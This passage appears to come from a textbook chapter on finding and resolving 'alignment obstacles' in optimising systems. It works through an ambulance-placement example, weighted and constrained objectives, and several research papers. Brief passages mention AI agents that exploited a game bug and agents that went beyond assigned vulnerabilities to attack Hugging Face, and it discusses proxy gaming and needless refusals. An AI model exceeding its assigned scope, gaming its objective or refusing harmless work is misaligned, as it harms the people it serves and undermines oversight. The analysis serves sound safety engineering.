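The starvation pattern is a useful prompt for finding obstacles when the system is an optimiser. For example, dispatch software that always sends the next free vehicle to the call it can reach soonest would leave a farmer outside town waiting as long as calls kept coming from town.

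Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their techniques on the London Ambulance Service, whose computerised dispatch system failed twice in October and November 1992. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that occurred in those failures and many others that could have occurred. This is encouraging but weak evidence of foresight, because they reconstructed the goal graph from the official inquiry's report on the failures, which analysts working in 1991 would not have had.

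### Learning obstacles from traces

Software can do more of the search if engineers write the goals and domain properties in a formal notation. Van Lamsweerde describes a method that combines a model checker, which searches every behaviour that the domain properties allow, with a learning program, which finds general rules that explain examples.

In his example, the goal is that a crew is mobilised by phone as soon as the dispatcher allocates its ambulance to an incident. The model checker first finds a trace (a sequence of events) in which the goal fails because the dispatcher allocates an ambulance and the crew ignores the call. It then finds a trace in which the goal succeeds. The learning program looks for a condition that holds only in the failed trace, and returns "the ambulance is allocated and the crew is not responsive". An engineer accepts or rejects this as an obstacle.

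The tools then add the assumption that the accepted obstacle never occurs and search again. The second round finds that the ambulance may not be ready, and a later round finds that the phone may not work. The search ends when the model checker finds no more failed traces. The set of obstacles is then complete relative to the stated domain properties. Users don't have to supply example traces, but the method cannot find an obstacle that involves an event missing from the model. For example, it will miss the phone obstacle if nobody has recorded that phones can break.

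### Optimising the candidate objective

Regression shows that the all-in-town placement would violate the critical goal, but not that the software would choose it. This placement would appear in a list of obstacles beside a flooded road and a caller who gives the wrong village. An analyst might even dismiss it, because no sensible dispatcher would leave the countryside without cover.

The extra step is to optimise the candidate objective in a model of the domain and check every critical goal at the optimum. Using the notation from earlier sections, engineers can do this as follows:

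1. Write down the feasible set X, the objective f and the domain assumptions, including the map and the pattern of calls.
2. Find an optimum x\* and record its score.
3. Check each critical goal at x\*, including goals that seem unrelated to the objective, such as the crews' legal rest periods.
4. If x\* violates a goal, optimise again with all the critical goals as constraints. If no option remains, the goals are unattainable or in conflict. Otherwise, the difference between the two scores is Δ, the cost of meeting the goals.
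5. If x\* satisfies every goal, look for another option with the same score that violates one.
6. Repeat the test for other plausible values of the domain assumptions.

For the ambulance service, the second step produces the placement with every ambulance in town, the third shows that this placement violates a critical goal, and the fourth produces the split fleet, which is 0.9 minutes slower. The managers would have learned this before buying the software.

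The sixth step matters because a test that uses average figures can pass when the real system would fail. Suppose that 15% of calls over the year are rural. Response times then average 8.75 minutes with every vehicle in town and 8.6 with the fleet split, so the software splits the fleet and the goal holds. But if the software repositions the vehicles for each shift, and only 8% of night calls are rural, the night averages are 7.0 minutes with every vehicle in town and 8.3 with the fleet split. The software would then bring every vehicle into town each evening, violating the goal.

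An exact solver can carry out this test for a placement problem, but no solver can find the true optimum for a large learned system. Engineers can instead train systems on the candidate objective in simulation, at several strengths of optimisation, and check the critical goals each time. A violation is evidence of an obstacle, especially if a version that meets the goal scores worse on the objective. A pass is weaker evidence that there is none, since Pan and colleagues found that behaviour could change abruptly as networks grew. Simulations can also produce violations that could not happen in the world. The agents that froze the plane in Riverraid, for example, exploited a bug in the game that a real aircraft does not have. Engineers need a way to tell such artefacts from violations that could really happen.

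### Estimating likelihood and severity

A thorough search produces more obstacles than anyone can resolve, so engineers have to rank them. Van Lamsweerde ranks them using probabilities. A goal's required degree of satisfaction is the minimum share of cases in which stakeholders need it to hold. In his example, the British ambulance standard requires an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. The severity of a violation is how far the estimated probability that the goal will hold falls below the required minimum.

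Engineers estimate the probability of each basic obstacle and pass it up the graph. If an obstacle O requires two sub-obstacles together, and these are independent, then

P(O) = P(O₁) · P(O₂) · P(O | O₁, O₂)

The last factor is the probability that the two sub-obstacles, when they do occur together, cause O. If either sub-obstacle can cause O alone, the formula is

P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O₁) · P(O | O₁)) · (1 − P(O₂) · P(O | O₂))

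In van Lamsweerde's illustrative figures, an ambulance crew is outside its familiar area in 20% of cases and its satellite navigation fails in 10%. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. The probability of getting lost is therefore 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.95, or 1.9%. Besides getting lost, traffic jams and breakdowns can make an ambulance late.

| Obstacle | Probability | Probability that it makes the ambulance late | Product |
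|---|---|---|---|
| Crew gets lost | 1.9% | 99% | 1.88% |
| Traffic jam | 2% | 98% | 1.96% |
| Breakdown | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

Combining the three obstacles gives a 4.3% chance that a mobilised ambulance arrives late, so this subgoal holds in 95.7% of cases. The goal above it also requires the service to allocate an ambulance, which happens in 98% of cases, and to mobilise it, which happens in about 99%. Multiplying the three success rates gives about 92.8%, 2.2 percentage points below the 95% standard. No obstacle alone would take the service below that standard. Getting lost and traffic jams together leave it 1.8 points short, so van Lamsweerde would resolve that pair first.

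An alignment obstacle fits this calculation less easily because it does not occur by chance. If the optimal plan stations every ambulance in town, the obstacle has a probability of 1 from the day the service installs the software, and only the location of the next call is uncertain. If 10% of life-threatening calls come from the country, at most 90% of such calls can get an ambulance in time.

The required percentage can also hide the problem. Suppose only 4% of life-threatening calls were rural. If nothing else went wrong, the all-in-town placement would meet the goal in 96% of cases and pass the 95% standard while failing every rural patient. A percentage of all calls is an average, so it has the same weakness as the mean response time. Engineers can avoid this by estimating the probability separately for each group the goal is meant to protect.

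The results depend on the accuracy of the estimates for the basic obstacles. Fahmideh, Beydoun and Low (2020), in *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services*, apply the same equations to a company moving its data to Amazon's storage service, using estimates from developers' experience and usage statistics. The probabilities range from 0.001 for a power cut at an Amazon data centre to 1 for disruption to jobs in the company's IT department, which the move itself causes. An alignment obstacle is likewise certain because optimising the proxy objective causes it.

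Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, warns that experts may be biased and that data may be sparse, expensive or out of date. He distinguishes uncertainty about the world, such as whether a sensor will break, from uncertainty about the estimated probability that it will, and has experts state a margin for each estimate. In the ambulance calculation, if the true failure rate for satellite navigation is between 5% and 20%, the probability of meeting the goal is between about 91.0% and 93.7%. The whole range is below the required 95%, so the managers don't need to pay for a better estimate to know that the service fails the standard.

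Margins do not correct for data from a different system. The 20% figure for crews outside their familiar area comes from the old way of placing vehicles, and it would probably rise if the new software made town crews cover the farms.

### The REAL study of automated braking

*From Failure to Alignment* presents REAL, a framework that finds obstacles by testing a machine-learning system in simulation and tracing its failures back to the goal model. The paper demonstrates REAL on a braking system. A neural network, YOLOv5, detects pedestrians in camera images and outputs a confidence score, and a conventional controller brakes when a pedestrian is too close.

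The search begins with a grammar, a set of rules for building test scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios, runs them in the driving simulator CARLA, and keeps and varies those that cause collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. Because the grammar produces every scenario, engineers can trace each failure to particular features of the domain.

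Some of these failures mean little. In extreme fog, for instance, no camera could see anything, and the designers never intended the car to drive. REAL therefore adds a filter, Φ_valid, which is true only of scenarios that are physically plausible and within the system's intended conditions of use. Writing θ for the features of a scenario and D(θ) for the domain with those features, a failure counts when

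D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ_valid(D(θ)) = true

The system does its specified task in an admissible situation, but the requirement still fails. The researchers excluded extreme fog but kept a 50% fog setting, judging that a car might plausibly be driving in it.

They ran five sets of experiments, changing a few features at a time:

- In 25 baseline runs with varied pedestrians and locations, the system detected both adults and children unreliably.
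- When only the pedestrian's size varied, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable.
- When distance and crossing direction varied, it failed at short distances, including once with an adult who seemed to blend into the background.
- When clothing varied, it braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes and remained unreliable for children.
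- In 50% fog, it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late. This test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian.

The researchers grouped the failures by hand into three obstacles: the pedestrian looks too small, the pedestrian does not stand out from the background, and the weather reduces visibility. They then tried five repairs.

| Repair | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but violations persisted at short distances |
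| Further training on 1,000 labelled images of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Brief retraining on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), and the late braking for brightly dressed adults stopped |
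| Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence | No separate measurement; the limits clarified what the system guarantees |

The researchers attribute the larger network's remaining failures to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra time.

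The second repair has the best results, but its extra training images came from a dataset made with CARLA, the same simulator used for the tests. The network may have learned what children look like in CARLA without becoming much better at recognising real ones. The perfect score in fog may also be based on very few runs. If the researchers repeated the original five runs with a child, five successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%.

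The study shows that the procedure can be carried out on a small system and that it connects test failures to stated assumptions. It had no comparison group, so it does not show that REAL works better than ordinary testing. The researchers also chose the goals and repairs themselves, without involving stakeholders. They acknowledge both limits. They also acknowledge that the improvements came from familiar techniques such as retraining, and that REAL provided a structure for choosing among them.

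### Capability or objective

All three obstacles in the REAL study concern capability, since a detector that recognised the child would normally have a lower loss. The second repair supports this reading, because training on more images of children removed the failures without a larger network, and the study describes no change to the loss function. The study does not report, however, how well the retrained network detected adults. If it got worse at this, the choice of objective would matter after all.

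The study's closest example of an alignment obstacle is the choice of a confidence threshold. When the researchers changed the network and its thresholds, the system failed to detect fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often, which conflicts with the soft goal of a smooth ride, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two. Suppose that in a year, a car with a low threshold brakes needlessly 50 times and detects every child, while a car with a high threshold brakes needlessly 5 times and fails to detect one child, whom it hits. An objective that counts all mistakes equally would count 50 for the low threshold and 6 for the high one, so optimising it would select the high threshold despite the collision.

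REAL's search would probably find the collision, but that alone would not explain why the designers' procedure chose that threshold. To find out, engineers would have to optimise the threshold again within each test and compare the scores. The framework could allow for this, since it lists retraining with a different objective as a possible repair, but none of the five repairs in the study involved such retraining.

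### Goals that depend on the available data

The braking study started with a simple goal and a ready-made detector, but most projects have to establish both. A police project in the United Kingdom shows how closely the two can depend on each other. *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026) describes using the KAOS method to design software that helps investigators prioritise suspects in cases of online child sexual abuse. The collaboration began in late 2020 and included software engineers, psychologists, linguists and machine-learning developers. In interviews, eleven investigators described their current work and what they needed from a new system.

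The team found that it could not refine goals and assign them to agents, the usual steps in KAOS, without studying the data. The police supplied 339 cases in four datasets, one of which had only eight cases. The datasets contained different kinds of material, including private messages, forum posts and group chats. Specialists labelled about 89,000 examples of behaviour and 111,000 of language. The coverage and quality of these labels limited which subgoals the team could assign to a machine-learning component.

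The method requires an agent to be capable of meeting the goals assigned to it. Engineers can usually tell from a conventional program's inputs and outputs whether it could meet a goal, but the police team could only judge a learned component after training and testing it. A poor result could send the team back to change the goals, the responsible agent or the data. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore added a separate process for finding and assessing data, with links to and from the other steps. They identify this process as missing from KAOS.

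The connection to alignment obstacles is a fairly direct inference from their account. When no data measure a goal, a team is under pressure to replace it with something the data do measure. For example, investigators may want to find the suspects who pose the greatest danger to children now, while the labels describe how suspects write. A model that ranks suspects by their language could do very well on its objective and still place a dangerous but reticent person near the bottom. Similarly, the US health-care software came to predict cost because cost was easy to obtain. Whenever a project revises a goal to suit its data, engineers should check the new objective against the original goal.

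This is an experience report from one confidential project, and it does not compare teams that used KAOS with teams that did not. It gives good evidence that the standard sequence of steps can fail, but much less evidence of how often the extended version prevents harm.

### Obstacles nobody has imagined

A critic can object that an analyst cannot list obstacles nobody has thought of, and that these are often the worst failures. If a list passes the domain-completeness test, the goal holds when none of the listed obstacles occurs, but the list is complete only relative to the domain properties the analyst has recorded.

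Van Lamsweerde and Letier offer a procedure for extending an incomplete list. Engineers add a catch-all obstacle, which says that the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles has occurred:

O\* = ◊(¬G′ ∧ ¬O′₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬O′ₙ)

Here G′ is the condition the goal requires at all times, and each O′ is the condition one of the obstacles describes. If O\* contradicts the domain properties, the list was already complete. Otherwise, the engineers try to think of specific ways O\* could occur. For the ambulance service, O\* describes a patient who waits too long even though a free vehicle is nearby, the road is open, the address is right and the crew knows the way. A dispatcher might then remember the locked gate at the end of a farm track. Adding O\* always makes the list formally complete, but the engineers learn of no new danger until someone thinks of a specific case like this.

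The REAL researchers "do not claim completeness with respect to all possible failures in the real world", because the search covers only the scenarios that the grammar can build and the filter admits. The reported experiments varied size, clothing, weather and a few other features. Testing what happens when a pedestrian falls over or a dog runs into the road would require new grammar rules. The researchers present REAL as a way to improve the grammar and the assumptions over time, but do not guarantee that repeating the cycle will ever reach a stable result.

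Optimising the candidate objective can uncover a harmful option that nobody imagined. Eight identical vehicles can wait at 20 posts in about 2.2 million ways. No analyst could examine them all, but a solver can find the one with the lowest mean response time, and the engineers then only need to check whether it meets the critical goals. They still have to think of the goals, describe the feasible set and get the domain assumptions right, but that is usually easier than predicting every way a system might fail.

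Finding alignment obstacles before deployment is easier only when the feasible set is well understood. The placement software can only assign vehicles to posts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more, and a model that allowed them only to exploit the assigned vulnerabilities would have left out both the message board and the attack. For such systems, the test can reveal some alignment obstacles, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. Engineers can, however, keep using O\* after deployment. If an ambulance arrives late and no known obstacle explains it, the list is incomplete, and engineers can start looking for the missing obstacle in the case record.

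## Removing an alignment obstacle

Once the ambulance managers know that their software would leave the countryside without cover, they have to change the goals, the assumptions, the objective, or the division of responsibility between people and software. Requirements engineers call such a change a resolution. The kind of retraining that repaired the pedestrian detector in the REAL study would not help, because the software already optimises its objective well.

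### Resolution strategies

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe nine ways to resolve an obstacle. Five eliminate it, one makes it rarer, and three tolerate it. They apply several to a problem at the London Ambulance Service, where crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the dispatch system had allocated. The service could have prevented this with a device that kept each vehicle at the station until it had an order. It could have let crews choose the vehicle, discouraged swaps with rewards and penalties, or asked crews to report each swap so that a radio operator could correct the records. Or it could have left the incident's location off the order printed at the station, so that only the terminal in the allocated vehicle displayed it. This would be risky if terminals often broke down, because a crew with a broken terminal wouldn't know where to go.

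The table applies all nine strategies to the placement software. Each can create an obstacle of its own.

| Strategy | Change to the ambulance service | Possible new obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the goal | Minimise the share of life-threatening calls that wait over 14 minutes | Once a call is late, a longer wait does not affect the score |
| Reassign responsibility | A dispatcher approves every placement | After hundreds of good placements, the dispatcher stops checking |
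| Prevent the obstacle | Make the 14-minute limit a constraint | On some days no placement meets it |
| Weaken the goal | Allow 45 minutes for outlying farms | The farmers never agreed to this |
| Transform the domain | Open a station near the farms | Its crews come from stations that need them |
| Reduce the obstacle | Count rural minutes more heavily | The right weight changes with the pattern of calls |
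| Restore the goal | Send a vehicle out after a rural patient has waited too long | The software's next run brings it back |
| Mitigate the harm | Train villagers to use defibrillators | The volunteers are away when someone needs them |
| Do nothing | Keep the objective as it is | The violation continues |

The last strategy is meant for obstacles with no significant consequences, so it is not an option for a critical goal.

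Restoration also works poorly when an optimiser causes the obstacle. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, the dispatch system detects that a crew has not responded and allocates another ambulance, which deals with an occasional lapse. But if the placement software recalculates every hour, a vehicle that a dispatcher sends to the farms will soon be back in town, because the placement with the lowest mean has not changed.

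Engineers often weaken a goal simply to make it realistic. For example, they change "a mobilised ambulance reaches the scene" to "a mobilised ambulance reaches the scene unless it breaks down", then carry the new condition through the rest of the goal graph. To weaken a critical goal, however, they need the stakeholders' consent. A limit of 45 minutes for farms would formally remove the alignment obstacle, but the farmer would still wait as long as before.

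Weak mitigation secures a lesser version of the goal, while strong mitigation secures the higher-level goal behind it. For example, if too much water flows into a mine, an alarm that gets the miners out in time still stops them from drowning. Villagers with defibrillators could likewise give some heart-attack patients timely help, which is the purpose of the 14-minute limit, even when the limit itself is missed.

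When two resolutions cost about the same, van Lamsweerde and Letier favour the one that resolves more obstacles. A station near the farms, for instance, would also help when a flood closes the road from town. They add that a new goal may interfere with existing ones, so engineers may have to look for conflicts again after each repair.

### Five versions of the ambulance objective

Most technical repairs change the optimisation problem itself. The managers could try five versions:

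- Weighted term: each rural minute counts double, so the software minimises 0.9 · T + 2 · 0.1 · C, where T and C are again the mean response times in town and in the country.
- Hard constraint: the software considers only placements that meet the 14-minute limit everywhere, and returns the one with the lowest mean.
- Strict order: the software first minimises the share of life-threatening calls that wait more than 14 minutes, and uses the mean only to break ties.
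- Separate objectives: the software lists the placements with the best trade-offs between T and C, and the managers choose one.
- Trusted baseline: the service already splits its fleet and trusts that plan, so the software adds half a minute to a placement's score for each vehicle it moves. Putting the whole fleet in town means moving three.

The table shows what each version returns when the only options are the split fleet and the all-in-town placement. In the last column, a closed road has put one farm out of range of every post.

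| Version | 10% of calls rural | 5% of calls rural | 10% rural, one farm out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term | Split | All in town | Split |
| Hard constraint | Split | Split | No placement |
| Strict order | Split | Split | Split |
| Separate objectives | Managers choose | Managers choose | Managers choose |
| Trusted baseline | Split | All in town | Split |

The weighted term fails when rural calls become rarer. Write w for the weight on each rural minute and p for the rural share of calls. Splitting the fleet adds 3 minutes to each town call and saves 18 on each rural one, so the software chooses the split when 18wp is greater than 3(1 − p), which means

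w > (1 − p)/(6p)

A weight above 1.5 is enough at p = 10%, but the weight must exceed about 3.2 at 5% and about 8.2 at 2%. A service that chose a weight of 2 and never revisited it would lose its rural cover as the rural population shrank, even with no change to the software. The 14-minute constraint still holds because it does not depend on p.

Obstacle reduction usually means using fines and rewards to change how people behave. For example, raising a library's fine for late returns might gradually reduce the number of late books. An exact optimiser, however, responds abruptly. A weight of 1.4 has no effect on the placement, but 1.6 changes it completely.

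### A goal that no weight can reach

The managers might set the weight at 4 to be safe. But suppose a third placement keeps most vehicles in the country.

| Placement | Mean in town | Mean in the country | 14-minute goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles in town | 5 min | 30 min | violated in the country |
| Fleet split | 8 min | 12 min | met |
| Most vehicles in the country | 9 min | 5 min | violated at the edge of town |

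With 10% of calls rural, the software now chooses the all-in-town placement for any weight on rural minutes below 1.44 and the mostly rural one for any weight above it. At exactly 1.44, these two tie at 8.82, while the split, the only placement that meets the goal, scores worse at 8.93. No weight makes the software choose the split, but a hard constraint does so immediately.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) raise this as their first objection to fixed weights. Deep learning developers often add a requirement to the loss function with a fixed coefficient, even when the requirement is not negotiable. If the problem is convex, some coefficient leads to the right solution. Otherwise, a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and it misses any that lie in a dent, as the split does here. To find out whether there is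 a dent at the required level, developers would have to solve the constrained problem first.

Their second objection is that finding a suitable coefficient can take repeated training runs. The coefficient sets how much weight the requirement gets relative to the rest of the objective, but nobody knows in advance what level of the requirement that weight will produce. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

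The third objection is about accountability. If the managers raise the limit from 14 minutes to 30, everyone can see that they have relaxed it, but lowering the weight on rural minutes from 1.6 to 1.4 looks like routine tuning even though it withdraws all cover from the farms.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a Lagrangian method, which still uses a weight but adjusts it during training. If g is the quantity that the requirement limits and ε is its permitted level, each step changes the weight λ to

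max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the model violates the requirement and falls when there is room to spare. In a test where a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, none of the fixed coefficients they tried landed on the target. The Lagrangian method did so across a wide range of step sizes.

The experiments are small and illustrate a position, but the mathematical point about dents does not depend on them. On a simple problem with such a dent, the Lagrangian method found the solution only with enough damping on the changes to λ. If the ambulance software used the undamped version with an exact solver, it could only switch between the two extreme placements, because at every weight one or the other scores best. For a problem this small, discarding the placements that break the limit is easier. Ramirez and colleagues also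 accept that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, and that weights are a reasonable choice for soft preferences.

A constraint can create a further obstacle even when it works as intended. Keeping a vehicle near the farms slows responses in town, so the best permitted placement tends to only just meet the limit. If the map slightly underestimates travel times, a journey planned at 13.9 minutes takes 14.5. The managers can guard against this by setting the software's limit at 12 minutes, though this raises the mean somewhat further.

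### When no placement meets the limit

Suppose the closed road leaves one farm 16 minutes from the nearest post. Every placement now breaks the limit, so the constrained problem has no solution. The solver returns an error, and the software runs a fallback that somebody may have written without much thought. If the fallback drops the constraint and tries again, it moves every vehicle into town, leaving the whole countryside without cover because one farm was beyond the limit.

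The constraint fails this way because it treats a placement that misses one farm the same as one that misses them all. Ranking the goals in strict order avoids this. The software first minimises the number of late responses to life-threatening calls, then chooses the placement with the lowest mean response time among those that tie, so everyone except that one farm keeps their cover.

A large penalty for each violation has nearly the same effect as a strict limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because they apply only when a requirement is broken. Suppose the software adds 1,000 minutes times the share of life-threatening calls that are late. The all-in-town placement, with 10% late, scores 107.5. If 4% of calls come from the edge of town, where the mostly rural placement is late, that placement scores 48.6. The split has no late calls and scores 8.4. The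 software therefore chooses the split, which it would not do under any weight on rural minutes. It can also still choose a placement when every option breaks the limit.

With a strict order, however, the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. If covering one more isolated house raised the mean from 8.4 to 12 minutes, the software would accept the change, and over 10,000 calls a year patients would wait 600 hours longer in total. The second goal also has almost no influence if the first is measured so finely, such as by the average number of seconds beyond the limit, that two placements almost never tie. The remedy is to treat small differences on the first goal as ties, but somebody has to decide what counts as small.

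### Keeping the objectives separate

A Pareto search keeps the objectives separate and looks for options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. People then choose among the options the search finds. None of the three ambulance placements dominates another, so the search lists all three, including the split that a weighted sum misses.

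Engineers generally use Pareto search when they don't know how much each objective should count, and weights when they do. Chen and Li (2022), in *The Weights can be Harmful*, sampled 29 software engineering papers that assumed known weights and found that 25 used a weighted search. They then tested both approaches on 38 systems and projects across three kinds of problem, including choosing software settings that affect both speed and memory use. In each case, they ran a Pareto search, used the known weights to pick one option from its results, and compared this with the best of several weighted searches. They judged both by the same weighted score, which should have favoured the weighted search.

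NSGA-II, the most widely used Pareto method, beat weighted search in 421 of 540 comparisons with two objectives (377 of these wins were statistically significant) and in 34 of 64 with three. This is probably because a Pareto search keeps a varied set of candidates, so it is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one. Weighted searches also depend on how engineers rescale objectives measured in different units, and no rescaling method was best in every case.

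The weighted searches often needed less computation to reach their best result, and the advantage of Pareto search was smallest when one objective had nearly all the weight. Chen and Li expect this advantage to become less clear with more than three objectives, where methods such as NSGA-II perform poorly. Their results concern how well each method searches, so they would not apply to an exact solver on a small placement problem. The study did not test whether either method protects critical goals, but it shows that keeping objectives separate need not lower the quality of the result, even when everyone agrees on the weights.

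In the ambulance service, a list of trade-offs would have shown the mean rural response time of 30 minutes before anyone chose that placement. But this protects the farmers only if the people choosing care about rural response times. A manager whose bonus depends on the overall mean could still put all the ambulances in town, and the obstacle would then be the manager instead of the software.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

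The fifth version penalises distance from a plan that people already trust. If d(x, x₀) is the number of vehicles that placement x moves from the trusted plan x₀, the software minimises

f(x) + β · d(x, x₀)

This approach is a softer form of the impact limits that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. It can protect goals nobody has listed, provided the baseline policy meets them. *Alignment via Generalization* cites earlier work that gives guarantees for this approach, based on how well the proxy and the true reward correlate under the baseline policy.

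Choosing the penalty's strength, β, raises the same difficulty as choosing a weight. When 10% of calls are rural, moving three vehicles into town lowers the mean by 0.9 minutes, so any β above 0.3 keeps the fleet split. When 5% are rural, the move lowers the mean by 1.95 minutes, and β must exceed 0.65. The half-minute penalty in the table is therefore large enough only in the first case. A much larger β would keep the vehicles where they are even when a new housing estate needed one.

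How well this repair works also depends on the baseline. If the old plan had a mean of 35 minutes in the country, staying close to it would preserve the violation. The repair is most useful where the present arrangement is acceptable and the main risk is that optimisation will make it worse.

### Aligned-PAC learning

A manager can list the critical goals of an ambulance service, but nobody can do this for a general assistant or a self-driving car. *Alignment via Generalization*, published in October 2026, proposes a framework for such cases called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a theory about how many examples a learner needs before it can be expected to do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC learning is about how many requirements a learner needs before it can be expected to do well on new requirements.

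The framework replaces the single objective with a population of requirements. Each has its own loss function, its own distribution of examples, and a threshold τ for the average loss that people will accept. Write L_t(h) for the average loss of a model h on requirement t. The aim is to minimise

Pr(L_t(h) > τ_t)

which is the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the population. Once the model meets a requirement, doing even better on it earns nothing. A driving model therefore can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating human steering more closely on empty roads. The hazard requirement can also carry substantial weight however rare hazards are in ordinary traffic.

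The ambulance service could have one requirement per village, for example that at most 5% of the village's life-threatening calls wait more than 14 minutes. The managers could tune the software on some villages and test it on the rest, but in practice they would tune it on all of them, since they have the full list. The framework is for tasks where any list of requirements covers only part of what people want.

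The paper's strongest results concern testing a finished model. In one procedure, testers draw requirements at random, test the model on fresh examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every test. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the testers want at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. The theorem guarantees this with 120 requirements and 35 examples of each. The guarantee holds for any model, however large, as long as the testers draw the requirements independently after training finishes. If developers use the results to change the model, they need a new test.

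It is far harder to measure exactly how much worse a model does on the whole population than on its training requirements. The paper measures this gap using the average squared amount by which the model exceeds the thresholds. Its simplest method needs about 14,000 fresh requirements to estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A more refined method needs fewer examples in total, but the number of requirements still quadruples each time the permitted error halves, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this in general.

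A second set of results concerns training. The method, proxy-boosting, repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise a weighted average of the losses on all the training requirements.
2. Test it on fresh examples of each requirement.
3. Raise the weights of the requirements on which it did worst relative to their thresholds, and start again.

The output is a mixture that picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it. With high probability, the mixture's average loss is below the threshold on every training requirement. The proof assumes that some single model meets practically every requirement in the population with a margin of γ. It also assumes that, for any set of weights, training finds a model whose weighted loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ.

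Both assumptions are demanding. The first rules out any goal conflict among the requirements. The second is a claim about neural network training that the paper assumes without proof. The number of rounds that the theorem shows to be sufficient is also large. With 100 requirements, γ − ξ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 24,000, and each round trains a new model. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

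The mixture can create a new obstacle, as the three ambulance placements show. Suppose the mean response time must be at most 8.5 minutes in town and 13 minutes in the country. The split placement easily meets both requirements, but it never minimises the weighted average used in each round, so an exact solver would produce only the two extreme placements. Using the all-in-town placement one night in four and the mostly rural one on the other three gives means of 8 and 11.25 minutes. This mixture meets both requirements, yet it breaks the 14-minute limit somewhere every night. A guarantee about average loss protects a critical goal only if the loss measures violations of that goal. The managers could therefore catch the problem by limiting the share of late calls in each area, since the mixture makes a quarter of rural calls late.

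The framework's objective also counts violations, so when a model can't meet every requirement, breaking one vital requirement scores better than breaking two trivial ones. The certificate has the same weakness, because the 5% of requirements that an accepted model may violate could include the most important one. Designers can give vital requirements more weight in the population, but then they face the old problem of choosing weights. It is safer to test every known critical goal separately and use random sampling for the rest.

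*Alignment via Generalization* has no general answer yet to how many training requirements a learner needs before it will satisfy unseen ones. It suggests building a population of requirements that represents what people want by having an AI agent propose requirements and look for missing ones, which might make it practical to collect 14,000 of them. But the agent may overlook the same things as the model under test, and many of its requirements may be near-duplicates. A model could then pass thousands of tests that all omit an important goal.

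### Constraints that depend on context

All these methods assume that somebody knows which requirements apply. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that identifying them is often the hardest part for general-purpose AI systems. For example, a request to summarise a document is harmless when the user owns it, but raises a privacy question when it contains someone else's data. The proposal was published in May 2026 as a position paper with no experiments.

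Their formal argument concerns two situations in which the available options have the same scores but people would want different choices. Suppose a helicopter can reach every farm within 14 minutes, but only on clear nights. The ambulances can all wait in town on those nights, but the service needs the split in fog. The road response times are the same in both cases, so the two placements still score 7.5 and 8.4. Any fixed weighting of these scores therefore picks the same placement every night, and that placement is wrong on some nights.

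A single score can still work if the designers include the weather, because a formula can then handle both kinds of night. Zhou and colleagues accept this, but argue that better weights cannot make up for missing information about which constraints apply. They consider a single score adequate when it ranks actions much as people would, when maximising it rarely breaks an active constraint, and when both remain true under stress tests. Developers can check these conditions, at least for the situations they think to test.

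Where a single score is inadequate, one proposal is for the system to first identify the goals, constraints and stakeholders involved. It would then discard every action that breaks an active constraint and choose among the rest by softer preferences, such as helpfulness and style. For example, if privacy is an active constraint, the system would reject any answer that breaches it, however helpful the answer is.

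The proposal also covers cases where no acceptable option is left. Zhou and colleagues treat asking a question, refusing, admitting uncertainty and referring the matter to a person as actions the system can choose. When a closed road makes the 14-minute limit unattainable, the placement software could alert a dispatcher instead of falling back on the mean. This helps only if a dispatcher is available and has a better option than approving the same fallback.

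Zhou and colleagues describe their work as a pathway rather than a complete algorithm, and name two obstacles it can create. Overly broad constraints make a system refuse harmless requests. The component that classifies situations can itself become a brittle proxy that works on familiar cases but fails on new or deliberately misleading ones. They suggest testing it with pairs of similar requests that call for different behaviour, and counting needless refusals as well as violations.

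A classification error can be worse than a badly chosen weight because it removes a constraint completely. If the software misclassifies a foggy night as clear, it brings every vehicle into town while the helicopter is grounded. The ambulance managers might reasonably apply the 14-minute limit to road vehicles every night. This makes the mean response on clear nights 0.9 minutes slower than necessary, but a mistaken forecast can no longer leave the farms without cover.
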